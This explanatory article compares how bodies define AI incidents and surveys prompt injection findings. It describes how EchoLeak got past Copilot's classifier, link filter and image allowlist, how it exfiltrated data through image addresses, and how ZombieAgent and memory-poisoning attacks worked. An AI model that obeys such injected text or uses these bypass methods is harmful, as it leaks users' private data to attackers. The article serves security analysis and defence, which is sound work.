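# When a Red-Team Finding Becomes a Real-World AI Incident

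## What separates a red-team finding, a near miss and an incident?

Red teaming means deliberately attacking or stress-testing a system, with its owner's consent or for research, to find out how it can cause harm. For example, a bank might pay outsiders to try to get its chatbot to reveal other customers' balances. AI companies, universities and government institutes red-team large language models (the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) and the products that other firms build on them. A red-team finding is a documented demonstration, made in a test, that someone can get the system to cause harm or that the system causes harm unprompted.

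An AI incident, in the strict sense, is an event in which an AI system has directly or indirectly led to harm. In a near miss, harm almost occurred but didn't. A red-team finding may never hurt anyone. The distinction matters because people count incidents, write laws about them and quote the totals. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) noted that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged as of July 2025, and their own definition included near misses as well as harm.

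### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from computer security. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could use, such as a website that lets anyone reset a password by guessing a four-digit code. An *exploit* is the technique, text or code that uses the flaw, such as a script that tries all ten thousand codes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) follows an international security standard and defines an *attack* as any attempt, successful or not, to damage, expose or steal an asset, or to use it without authorization. Known software vulnerabilities often receive a public CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that everyone who runs the software can track the same flaw and its fix.

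Language models also have weaknesses that arise because they receive both instructions and the material to work on as text. A *jailbreak* is user input that makes a model do what its developer trained or set it to refuse. For example, a user might get a working computer virus by asking for it inside a short story. *Prompt injection* is text that a model obeys as an instruction against the wishes of its user or operator. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system, as when a visitor to a car dealer's chatbot tells it to forget the dealer's rules and offer a car for a dollar. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in content that the model reads while working, as when a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling any AI screener to rank that candidate first.

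Jailbreaks and prompt injections can use identical wording, but they override different people's wishes. A user who jailbreaks a model gets past the developer's refusals. In an indirect injection, a third party places text where the model will read it, and the user is usually a victim who doesn't know it is there.

An *AI agent* is a system built on a language model that takes actions through tools, over many steps. Asked to arrange a trip, an agent might search for flights, check a calendar, pay for a ticket and email the itinerary. Injection can do more harm through an agent than through a chatbot, because an agent that follows instructions hidden in text can send money rather than just give a bad answer. It is also harder to work out afterwards what happened. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a problem with a simpler AI system may involve only one input and one output, whereas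 an agent's incident can span reasoning steps, tool calls and stored memory.

### Six stages between a test and a victim

The six stages below are this reference's own, and no standards body or database uses them. They separate events that published definitions group together in different ways. The running example is an invented email assistant that summarizes its user's inbox, drafts replies and can forward messages. It also follows instructions in text the user can't see.

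1. A weakness shown in a test. A researcher sets up a copy of the assistant with a dummy mailbox and sends it an email with white text on a white background, telling it to find the latest invoice and forward it to a certain address. The assistant does so. The invoice is fake and the address is the researcher's own.
2. A weakness shown in a shipped product. She repeats the trick on the version that customers buy, using two accounts that belong to her, and tells the company.
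3. Attack material found in the wild, meaning outside research, on systems or sites that the researchers did not set up. A spam-filtering firm comes across emails with a similar hidden instruction, and no researcher wrote them. Nobody knows whether any has reached a mailbox with the assistant switched on.
4. An attempt that reaches a live system. One of the emails lands in the inbox of an accountancy firm that uses the assistant. The assistant processes it, but the invoice never reaches the attacker.
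5. An attempt that works. At another firm the assistant forwards a real invoice to the attacker, with a client's name, address and bank details on it.
6. Harm to someone. Posing as the accountants, the attacker writes to the client, who pays $40,000 into the wrong account.

Each stage is based on what people know, which can lag well behind what has happened. By the time the spam-filtering firm finds the emails, a client may already have lost money and blamed ordinary fraud. Real cases can also skip stages. An attacker may find a weakness before any tester does, in which case the public first learns of it after someone has been harmed.

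Most of what the public knows about attacks on AI systems comes from research findings rather than incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues find an extensive academic literature but relatively few documented incidents in operation, which they attribute to attackers preferring cheaper and more reliable methods such as phishing and stolen passwords. The studies they cite for that preference date from 2023 and 2024, when far fewer firms had given AI agents access to their mail and files, so they are weak evidence of what attackers prefer now.

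### Four vocabularies, one email assistant

The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), whose members are mostly rich countries, draws its line at actual harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development or use of AI systems, or a malfunction in one, leads directly or indirectly to harm of certain kinds. The kinds are:

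- injury or harm to people's health, including mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, with financial loss and damage to an organization's reputation counting as harm to property.

A *serious* incident involves a more severe form of one of these harms, such as a death or an irreversible disruption of infrastructure. Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction decide what is severe enough, and they allow that many small incidents can add up to a serious one. An AI *hazard* is defined in the same words as an incident, except that the event "could plausibly lead to" the harm. Perset and Aranda explicitly count near misses as hazards.

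The AI Incident Database, a public archive that opened in 2020, also counts near harm as an incident. Its current rules, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), define an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. The definition says "alleged" because the editors record what sources claim without ruling on whether it's true. Harm that has yet to occur, or that nobody has yet detected, is an *issue*. The database added that category in 2022 because reports that didn't meet the test for an incident had piled up in its review queue. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the example of a report that small changes to a street sign can fool image-recognition software. The paper did not class this as an incident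 because nobody had yet exploited the weakness.

*Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), a set of AI Incident Database slides for a US government workshop, argues for the word "incident" on the grounds that "accident" and "failure" exclude intentional harm, while "vulnerability" and "hazard" don't refer to events.

A third definition comes from AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), an independent repository. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026), AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden, publicly known event that amounts to a disruption, a loss or some kind of crisis, and that "causes or potentially causes harm". Potential harm is enough, but an event that stays secret doesn't count, for example when a company quietly repays a defrauded client.

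*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), classifies harms rather than incidents. It uses *harm event* for cases where harm definitely occurred and *harm issue* for cases where harm did not occur but had a reasonable probability of doing so. A near miss is a harm issue in which the danger was imminent. The framework also requires an identifiable person, organization or thing that experienced the event, and a direct link to the AI, meaning the harm would not have happened without the AI's behavior. It separates tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income, from intangible harm, such as distress or a damaged reputation.

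None of these bodies has ruled on the invented email assistant, so the table applies their wording to it.

| Stage | OECD | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test on a copy | Hazard | Issue | Probably nothing, since there is no disruption or loss | Arguably nothing, since nobody outside the test faces any danger |
| 2. Shown in the shipped product | Hazard | Issue | Probably nothing, unless the news sets off a crisis | Harm issue |
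| 3. Hidden text found in the wild | Hazard | Issue | Unclear | Harm issue |
| 4. Email reaches a firm, invoice stays put | Hazard (near miss) | Incident if something outside the assistant prevented the leak; usually not if its own filter did | Possibly an incident, if it becomes public | Near miss, a kind of harm issue |
| 5. Invoice goes to the attacker | Incident, if the leak violates the client's rights or damages the firm | Incident | Incident, if it becomes public | Harm event, intangible |
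| 6. Client loses $40,000 | Incident | Incident | Incident, if it becomes public | Harm event, tangible |

The definitions differ most on the failed attempt at the accountancy firm. Suppose the invoice never arrived because a hosting company had closed the attacker's mailbox that morning. The AI Incident Database would class this as near harm, and therefore as an incident, while the OECD would class it as a hazard. If the assistant's own filter had recognized the hidden text and stopped instead, the attempt would usually not count as near harm, because Atherton and McGregor require whatever prevented the harm to be independent of the system. In their example, a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power is a case of near harm, but a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually isn't. They also warn editors against treating every blocked probe as near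 harm.

That rule is sensible, but it leaves some cases unclear. In their guidance on exploits, Atherton and McGregor also accept a "failed step" as the thing that saved the victim. An assistant that obeys the hidden text but garbles the attacker's address has failed a step without any outside help, and an editor could decide that case either way. The rule also means that attempts stopped by a filter normally aren't counted as incidents, which makes it harder to learn how often attackers try.

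The leaked invoice may have harmed someone before any money moves, depending on what was on it. Bank details and a home address probably bring it under the OECD's clause on legal duties that protect fundamental rights, which include privacy. An invoice with nothing private on it might not qualify. Atherton and McGregor treat actual unauthorized disclosure as enough. Under the CSET framework, the harm is intangible until the client pays, and Hoffmann and Frase concede that reasonable people often disagree about whether intangible harm has occurred.

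The OECD's "hazard" category is very broad. It includes a demonstration on a laboratory copy, a weakness in a product on sale and an attack that failed by luck, although these differ enormously in how close anyone came to harm. Telling when a finding becomes an incident requires finer distinctions.

### Why security specialists mean something else

A computer-security team would count sending the invoice to the attacker as an incident, even if the client lost no money. The US Department of Energy's *Incident* definition covers an occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of an information system. Disclosing the invoice breaches confidentiality, and the definition requires no further harm. The word "imminently" probably brings in the failed attempt at the accountancy firm as well. Some official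 usage is broader. The IT Law Wiki quotes a US directive under which a cyber incident may include a vulnerability that someone could exploit, and the researcher's demonstration on the shipped product meets that description.

Security and safety reports can also differ on who the victim is. Pustozerova and colleagues describe security reporting as assuming an attacker and a victim, where the victim is the operator of the system that the attacker broke into. They say that safety work protects outsiders from the AI system, while security work protects the AI system from malicious outsiders. So the accountancy firm's security team will record the firm as the victim of the leak, and will want to know who sent the email and how to fix the vulnerability. The AI Incident Database or the OECD will care at least as much about the client, and may be concerned only with the client. Both accounts can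 be accurate, even though they identify different victims and different starting points for the incident.

The phrase "without lawful authority" means that a tester who reads a dummy mailbox, or breaks into a network whose owner hired her to do it, hasn't caused a security incident. Every technical step matches a real attack, and the only difference is that she has permission. A test that reaches machines whose owners never agreed to it therefore loses that protection, whatever the tester intended.

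### Where one incident ends and the next begins

Suppose the attacker sends the hidden text to 300 accountancy firms. At twelve of them the assistant leaks an invoice, three clients pay the wrong account, and a year later one client sues. One could defensibly count this as one, three, twelve or 300 incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list the problem as unsolved. They say it is unclear when an incident begins and ends, whether a recurring failure counts once or many times, and how to count one model's harm when it is spread over many people or deployments.

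Perset and Aranda's phrase "series of events" allows several events to be counted as one incident but doesn't require it. In the AI Incident Database, which has the most detailed rules, an article or court filing is a *report*, and one incident can have any number of reports. The client's lawsuit therefore adds a report but not a new incident. A coordinated campaign can be one incident if the same people ran it with the same tools and aim. Part of the campaign can also have its own record if its date, victim or consequences are independently documented and useful to someone searching. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to create separate records just to have one for every target. Repeats can be classed as *variants*, which are distinct events involving the same system and substantially similar causes and harms. The twelve leaks fit this definition fairly well. Under these rules, an editor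 might create one record for the attacker's campaign, or four if each paying client's story is well documented.

A vulnerability database could list a flaw once, however many firms an attacker robbed by exploiting it. The number of listed flaws therefore can't be expected to rise with the number of listed harms.

### What the totals count

The AI Incident Database held over 750 incidents in September 2024 (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*) and 1,366 in March 2026 (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*). A little later, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which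 tracks the news.

The six-to-one gap must come mostly from how each collection is compiled, because the definitions can't explain it. If anything, the definitions would make the AI Incident Database the larger collection, since it includes near harm, which the OECD classifies as a hazard.

People add entries to the AI Incident Database by hand. Mengesha and colleagues report that it had received 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named contributors had sent 4,932. Judging by their correspondence with the database, most contributors come across an article about an incident and send it in. Editors then decide whether the article describes a discrete event and whether the database already has it.

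The OECD's monitor runs on software. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the procedure in use since November 2024:

1. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into an "event".
2. A small language model throws out AI-related events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, working from a summary.
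3. Language models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. If two of three articles come out as hazards, an event that began as an incident becomes a hazard.
4. The software compares the summary of each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor, and a language model decides whether they belong together.

About 1,000 AI-related events are screened each day. The OECD puts the number identified as incidents or hazards at around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another.

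This design causes several distortions. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. Press coverage of a serious case lasts much longer, from the first report to stories about the victim's family, the lawsuit and the anniversary, so one death can become several incidents. The majority rule also makes the label depend on how journalists describe a case. A red-team finding will be labelled a hazard if most newspapers cover it as a danger, but may well be labelled an incident if most describe it as damage already done. Mengesha and colleagues found that the monitor includes accounts of potential vulnerabilities and what they call composite narratives, which are articles about a pattern rather than a single event.

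They also measured the effect on one topic, chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it. They found 77 entries that fully matched among the monitor's US entries for 2025. After they removed composite narratives and duplicates, three individual cases remained.

Human editing did not solve the problem entirely. The AI Incident Database, the best-known list of AI incidents, had 12 full matches for the same topic and year, and only six were individual cases. Three were composite narratives, and the other three were red-team findings, reports of safety tests in which testers had got chatbots to give the harmful answers. Under Atherton and McGregor's October 2026 rules, model errors that stay inside testing and have no further consequence are left out of the collection by default, unless a source documents a concrete event with harm or near harm.

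An older sample gives a rough idea of how much the incident count depends on including near misses. Annotators applied CSET's first set of categories to 100 incidents in the AI Incident Database. They found that harm had occurred in 41 and that 15 were near misses, but could not tell for the other 44. A definition that requires actual harm, as the OECD's does, would include between 41 and 85 of the 100. The uncertain cases outnumber the near misses by almost three to one, so better sources would do more than a better definition to make the count more certain.

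*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) is the most careful attempt so far to clean up the records. It used the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor as they stood in early September. It first screened every OECD entry for whether harm had occurred and whether an AI system had contributed, which removed hazards and irrelevant stories. It then grouped records across the three sources and merged each OECD entry that duplicated an incident from the other two into that incident. A harmful event or an ongoing episode counted once, together with any later lawsuit or investigation. This left 9,001 incidents since the start of 2016, of which 2,872 came from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC combined and 6,129 appeared only in the OECD monitor.

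That last figure is about a third below the 9,218 incidents that Mengesha and colleagues had found in the monitor some months earlier. The comparison is rough, since the monitor had kept growing, the later study excludes anything before 2016, and some OECD entries are now counted under the other two sources. Still, much of the monitor's total evidently consisted of duplicates and events without harm. Allmendinger and colleagues wanted to compare incidents with what companies tell investors about their risks, so the 1,901 incidents in the study's subtitle are only those for which they had a company's US securities filings from both before and after the event.

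Screening and merging can remove entries that don't belong in a database, but they can't add incidents that nobody reported. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel: someone has to detect the harm, recognize that an AI system caused it, record it and pass the record on, and then the report has to be picked up by the database and judged within scope. The fraud against the invented accountancy firm's client would most likely drop out at the second step. The client and the police can see only a fake payment request, of a kind that existed long before email assistants, because the white text that started it is in somebody else's mailbox.

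A rising number of incidents also doesn't show that AI systems are getting more dangerous, because the number of people using them is rising too. For the self-harm question, Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's published figures and some generous assumptions to estimate that US conversations in which a chatbot responded badly rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Conversations in which users sought that kind of help roughly tripled over the same period, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a bad response fell from about 60 percent to about a third.

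## Which prompt injection findings were fixed before any known attack?

The invented email assistant has a close real counterpart. In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, Word and Teams, leak a company's confidential data. They told Microsoft, which fixed the flaw before they published it that June. No victim is known. Several other prominent findings were also fixed before publication, with no known victims, but in at least two cases from 2026 the company had still not fixed the flaw when the researchers published.

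### Why models follow instructions they find

A language model takes its input as one long text. When an employee asks Copilot to summarize her inbox, that text contains Microsoft's standing instructions, her request and the emails. The application can label the emails to show where they came from, but the labels are just more text and the model may not follow them, so nothing reliably distinguishes instructions from content the model should only read.

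Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, and largely solved it. An attacker types a database command into a box meant for something like a surname, and a badly written website runs it. A website can prevent this by sending its own command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study of the Copilot flaw, point out that natural language has no comparable fixed structure to check. Blocking every email that contains a request wouldn't work either, because many ordinary office emails contain one.

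A successful injection may only spoil a summary, but an attacker can use one to steal information when the system has private data, exposure to text from outsiders and a way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. According to The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026), the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail and Slack supply all three by default. An attacker can't steal private data through an assistant that reads only public web pages or has no way to send information out.

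An attacker can steal data through something as ordinary as an image. When a browser loads an image, it sends the image's full web address to the server that hosts it. If an assistant puts a password into that address, whoever runs the server receives the password.

The trifecta only describes theft. An agent can do other damage, such as deleting files, without all three.

### From the user's prompt to the web page

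Willison also named prompt injection, in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. Perez and Ribeiro (2022), as Reddy and Gujral summarize them, identified two aims an attacker might have: getting the model to do a different task (goal hijacking) and getting it to reveal its hidden instructions (prompt leaking). In the early examples, the attacker was the person typing into the chatbot, so the usual victim was whoever had built it, and the usual harm was embarrassment.

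"Not What You've Signed Up For" (Greshake et al., 2023) showed that an attacker didn't need access to a chatbot to manipulate it. In the paper's demonstration, a chatbot read a web page containing hidden text and overrode its own rules. This technique, called indirect prompt injection, let attackers reach strangers through whatever their assistants read.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Copilot that came to light in February 2024 and was fixed by Microsoft that July. An emailed injection made Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link, and the attack worked only if the user clicked that link. Few assistants could read email at the time, but over 10,000 businesses had integrated Copilot into their work by mid-2024, according to Reddy and Gujral. They describe prompt injection before 2025 as largely theoretical, with no confirmed breaches, although researchers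 had already broken a shipped version of Copilot.

### EchoLeak

The 2025 attack no longer required the victim to click anything. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim's own account of it. The attacker emails an employee, who doesn't need to open the message. When she later asks Copilot a question, it searches her mailbox and files for relevant material. If it retrieves the attacker's email, the instructions in it enter the same stream of text as her question. The researchers made retrieval more likely by writing a long email that touched on many subjects an employee might ask about. Following the instructions, Copilot puts the most sensitive information in its context into the address of an image in its answer. Her browser loads the image automatically, and the attacker reads the data in his server's logs.

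Microsoft had anticipated much of this, and the researchers had to get past several safeguards:

- A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions. The researchers worded the email as a request to its human reader and never mentioned AI, so it passed.
- A filter removed external links and images from Copilot's answers, but it recognized only some of the ways of writing them.
- The browser would load images only from an approved list of addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request.
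- Copilot normally refers to the emails it draws on. The attacker's email included an instruction not to, so the employee would have had no clue to where the leak began.

Willison (2025), in a post on *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

The fix took four or five months. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the complete fix to May, and Microsoft's advisory and Aim's findings both came out on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that five months was on the very high side for a flaw like this. He attributed the delay partly to the time it took to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the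 problem to them. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

A Microsoft spokesperson thanked Aim for reporting the issue "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted". Ravia repeats Microsoft's assurance that the flaw affected no customers, but says only that Aim knew of no affected customers.

Microsoft was in a good position to find out whether anyone had exploited the flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the flaw's public record, lists Copilot as a service that only Microsoft hosts, so Microsoft would have held any logs of Copilot's answers and of the Teams service's fetches. An answer containing an image address that led through Teams to an unknown server should have been unusual enough to search for. A customer's security staff could have seen much less, because on their network the theft would have looked like a browser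 loading an image from Microsoft.

However, neither the statement to Goldman nor the public record describes such a search or says how far back the logs went. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, did record "Exploitation: none" on 14 June 2025, but that was three days after publication, so the entry is very unlikely to reflect an independent search of Microsoft's logs. The claim that no customer was harmed is believable, but it rests on Microsoft's word.

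EchoLeak is therefore a "hazard" under the OECD's definitions and an "issue" under the AI Incident Database's. Reddy and Gujral call it a "real-world" exploit that caused concrete data theft in a production system, but the only documented leaks happened in Aim's own tests of the real product.

Severity scores measure what an attack could do, not whether anyone has used the flaw. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while analysts at the US government's National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. Microsoft judged that an attack would cross from one security zone into another and could tamper with some data. The database's analysts judged that it would do neither.

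### The findings since

Pustozerova and colleagues list three other flaws alongside EchoLeak, all in products from Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub. No attack using any of them is publicly known.

- CVE-2025-53773 affected GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Text in a project could get it to switch off its own requests for approval and then run commands on the programmer's computer. Microsoft patched it in August 2025.
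- CVE-2026-21520, nicknamed ShareLeak, affected Copilot Studio, a tool for building a company's own agents. Text that an outsider submitted through a form could make an agent send out company data. Microsoft fixed it in January 2026.
- CVE-2026-24307, nicknamed Reprompt, affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version. One click on a crafted link was enough to steal data. The security firm Varonis reported it in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it the following January, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*.

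In June 2026 Varonis disclosed a similar attack, SearchLeak, on the business version of Copilot. It used a link to a genuine Microsoft address with instructions for Copilot embedded in it. When the victim clicked the link, Copilot searched their mailbox and sent out what it found, such as a login code. Microsoft fixed this on its servers too and said it had no evidence of malicious use. It rated the flaw critical on its own scale, although the standard severity score was a moderate 6.5 because the victim had to click the link.

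SearchLeak also shows how incident statistics can count a red-team finding as harm. The OECD's incident monitor lists it as *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), and a machine-written explanation of the entry's label describes the attack as "directly causing harm through unauthorized data exfiltration". No data theft through SearchLeak is known outside Varonis's demonstration.

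The Next Web presented four pieces of research from July 2026 as examples of one underlying flaw in AI agents, but only one is plainly prompt injection. Researchers emailed instructions to an agent that keeps notes about its users between conversations, and in more than half of cases the agent saved the instructions to its long-term memory without telling the user. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of attack with a real mail server and counted it as a success only if the agent stored a false memory, did not tell the user and later acted on it. One email was enough in 49 of 56 test cases on OpenClaw, a personal agent, running GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code tools and running Sonnet 4.6. The Next Web does not mention a vendor's fix or an attack on real users.

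The second July finding concerned Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Researchers at Manifold Security showed that another extension in the same browser could forge a click and start Claude on one of nine preset tasks, including reading the user's Gmail, documents or calendar. By default, the user had to approve the reading, but in "Act without asking" mode Claude proceeded without approval. Manifold classed this as indirect prompt injection, although the attacker can only choose among instructions written by Anthropic.

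Anthropic closed two reports from Manifold without fixing the weaknesses they described. According to The Hacker News (2026), Manifold reported the forged click on 21 May, together with a second weakness that nobody could yet exploit from outside. Anthropic acknowledged both reports the next day. It then closed the first, saying it was already tracking the cause under an earlier report, and the second, which it classed as informative. The Hacker News unpacked the 7 July version and found both weaknesses still there. As of 14 July there was no patch, CVE or public advisory, and the article mentions no attack.

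The other two July items hardly involve a vendor's flaw. Katie Paxton-Fear and colleagues at the security firm Semgrep spent about an hour and less than £75 tampering with a freely downloadable model. Ten doctored training examples were enough to make it write code with a hidden security hole. The researchers had poisoned the model themselves, so no company had anything to patch. PromptArmor, another security firm, surveyed 2,517 connectors for ChatGPT and Claude and found that 931 had changed within six weeks. Such changes are a reason to distrust old security reviews, but they aren't attacks.

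Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes how a web page's author could obtain a user's chat history when the user asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to summarize the page. The page held encrypted instructions, which safety filters couldn't read but Grok could decrypt. Adversa AI told xAI in June and could still reproduce the attack on 19 August, the day before it published. It withheld the working attack text and said it published the finding so that others could build defenses. No attack on real users is publicly known.

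### Why a patch doesn't end the problem

Manifold says one line of code would stop the forged click by rejecting any click that a script produced. Most prompt injection findings don't have a fix like that. EchoLeak's instructions arrived in an email, and the data left through Teams. In SearchLeak, a year later, the instructions arrived in a link, and the data left through Bing's image search, another Microsoft service on Copilot's approved list. Microsoft had blocked the routes EchoLeak used, but Copilot still followed instructions it found in text.

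*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, in which hidden instructions in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research feature send data from a Gmail inbox to an attacker's web address. OpenAI received the report in June 2025 and fixed the flaw in early August, with no known victims. ChatGPT also began refusing to add data to web addresses. The security firm Radware got around that rule with an attack it called ZombieAgent, which leaked data one character at a time, according to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that OpenAI patched the flaw in December 2025.

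Researchers disagree somewhat about the underlying fault. Gruss attributes it to agents handling trusted and untrusted data "in the same 'thought process'", which suggests that a full fix needs either better models or a new design. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) blames inadequate isolation, because companies let AI agents operate in browsers where people are logged in to their banks and email. These diagnoses are compatible, but the second is more useful in the short run because a company can limit what an agent can reach without waiting for a model that never follows instructions in hidden text.

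Asking the user to approve each action can fail as a defense. In August 2026, the security firm Zenity demonstrated a set of attacks called PleaseFix. Notebookcheck reports that one malicious email and an ordinary request to summarize the inbox were enough to make Claude in Chrome leak the contents of a Gmail account and share the user's entire Google Drive. This worked even in the mode in which Claude asks before acting. A month later, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that rogue extensions could manipulate Claude in Chrome and the AI agents in four other browser products.

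Whether a flaw gets a patch or a CVE number depends partly on who makes the product, because vendors disagree about which flaws they must fix. In July 2026 the security firm LayerX disclosed BioShocking, a trick that got six AI browsers to hand over passwords by making them act as if they were inside a game. The security vendor PointGuard AI's post *BioShocking Tricks AI Browsers Into Handing Over User Passwords* says that OpenAI fixed its browser, Anthropic's patch reportedly failed, Perplexity declined to act and three smaller companies didn't reply.

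The more thorough fixes make the product less useful. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outsiders' emails apart from a company's own documents, but concede that Copilot might then miss relevant information. Aim's accounts conflict on whether customers could have protected themselves this way from the start. Ravia says that no setting would have prevented the attack, while Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a question-and-answer page, says that organizations could set Copilot to ignore external email. An accountancy firm that chose that setting couldn't use Copilot to summarize a client's email.

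## What have real prompt injection attacks done?

Attackers have put instructions for AI systems on many web pages, but there is little evidence that AI systems outside tests have obeyed them. Only one of the best-documented attacks has an identified victim, Cline, a company that makes a programming assistant. In February 2026 someone used a stolen credential to publish a tampered version of Cline's software. The thief most likely got the credential by making an AI agent follow instructions in the title of a bug report.

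### Found, obeyed or harmful

Reports on prompt injection often merge three kinds of evidence. The first is a payload, the attacker's text, that a researcher finds somewhere an AI system could read it. A payload on a web page is at stage 3 of the six stages. The second is an AI system obeying the payload, which is stage 5 if the system is the victim's own. The third is harm to a person or company, which is stage 6. A page can stay online for years without an agent visiting it, and an agent that does visit may ignore the payload or be unable to carry it out.

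Press coverage and incident databases sometimes claim more than their sources reported. In April 2026 Google published a scan of the web for hidden instructions. AI News (2026) wrote that web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents", although Google had reported only what was on the pages. In July the security firm Zscaler described a website that asks AI agents for a small payment. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), attributes financial losses to the attack and calls the harm "realized, not just potential". Rescana, another security firm, wrote of "confirmed cryptocurrency payments". Zscaler had named no victim and had seen only its own AI agents pay, in a test without real money.

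### What scans of the web have found

Google published the largest scan, *AI threats in the wild*, on 23 April 2026. It used Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. The search had three steps:

1. Software picked out pages containing typical phrases, such as "if you are an AI".
2. Google's Gemini model judged what the text was for and whether it looked out of place on the page.
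3. People reviewed the results.

The second and third steps were needed because most pages with these phrases were harmless, and many were articles about prompt injection.

Much of what remained was harmless too. Some site owners had hidden pranks in their pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* cites an instruction to "tweet like a bird". Others tried to get AI tools to add useful context to their summaries or to recommend the site owner's business over its competitors. Some tried to keep AI agents away, including one who sent them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of pages contained prompts meant to steal data, and several contained commands to delete the files of anyone whose assistant read the page. Google thought the deletion command it examined was unlikely to work, and attributed most of these cases to individual site owners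 running experiments or playing pranks. It saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025.

Malicious cases rose 32 percent between the November 2025 and February 2026 snapshots. Google didn't publish the counts, so the rise could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. It also didn't say whether it had adjusted for the size of each snapshot. The figure supports Google's view that interest is growing, but it doesn't show how common the attacks are.

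Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents* in March 2026. It drew on telemetry, the data a security company collects from its own monitoring. Unit 42 catalogued 22 techniques for building a payload, such as shrinking text until it is invisible, splitting a command across several parts of a page and swapping Latin letters for identical-looking Cyrillic ones. Few attackers seem to need such tricks. Plain visible text was the most common way to deliver a payload, at 38 percent, and 85 percent of the methods for getting a model to comply were social engineering, such as posing as an administrator.

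The most common aim, at 29 percent, was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output, such as a recipe for flan. Data destruction was second, at 14 percent. Unit 42 graded severity by what the attacker wanted because it had little information about which payloads succeed. A hidden line telling AI systems to delete their database is therefore rated "critical", whether or not any system with a database has read it.

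Unit 42's most convincing case dates from December 2025. A scam page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and made-up customer comments. It also contained 24 attempts, hidden in different ways, to make an AI ad reviewer approve the ad. The attacker was evidently after money and had put some work into these attempts. But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled an ad reviewer in actual use.

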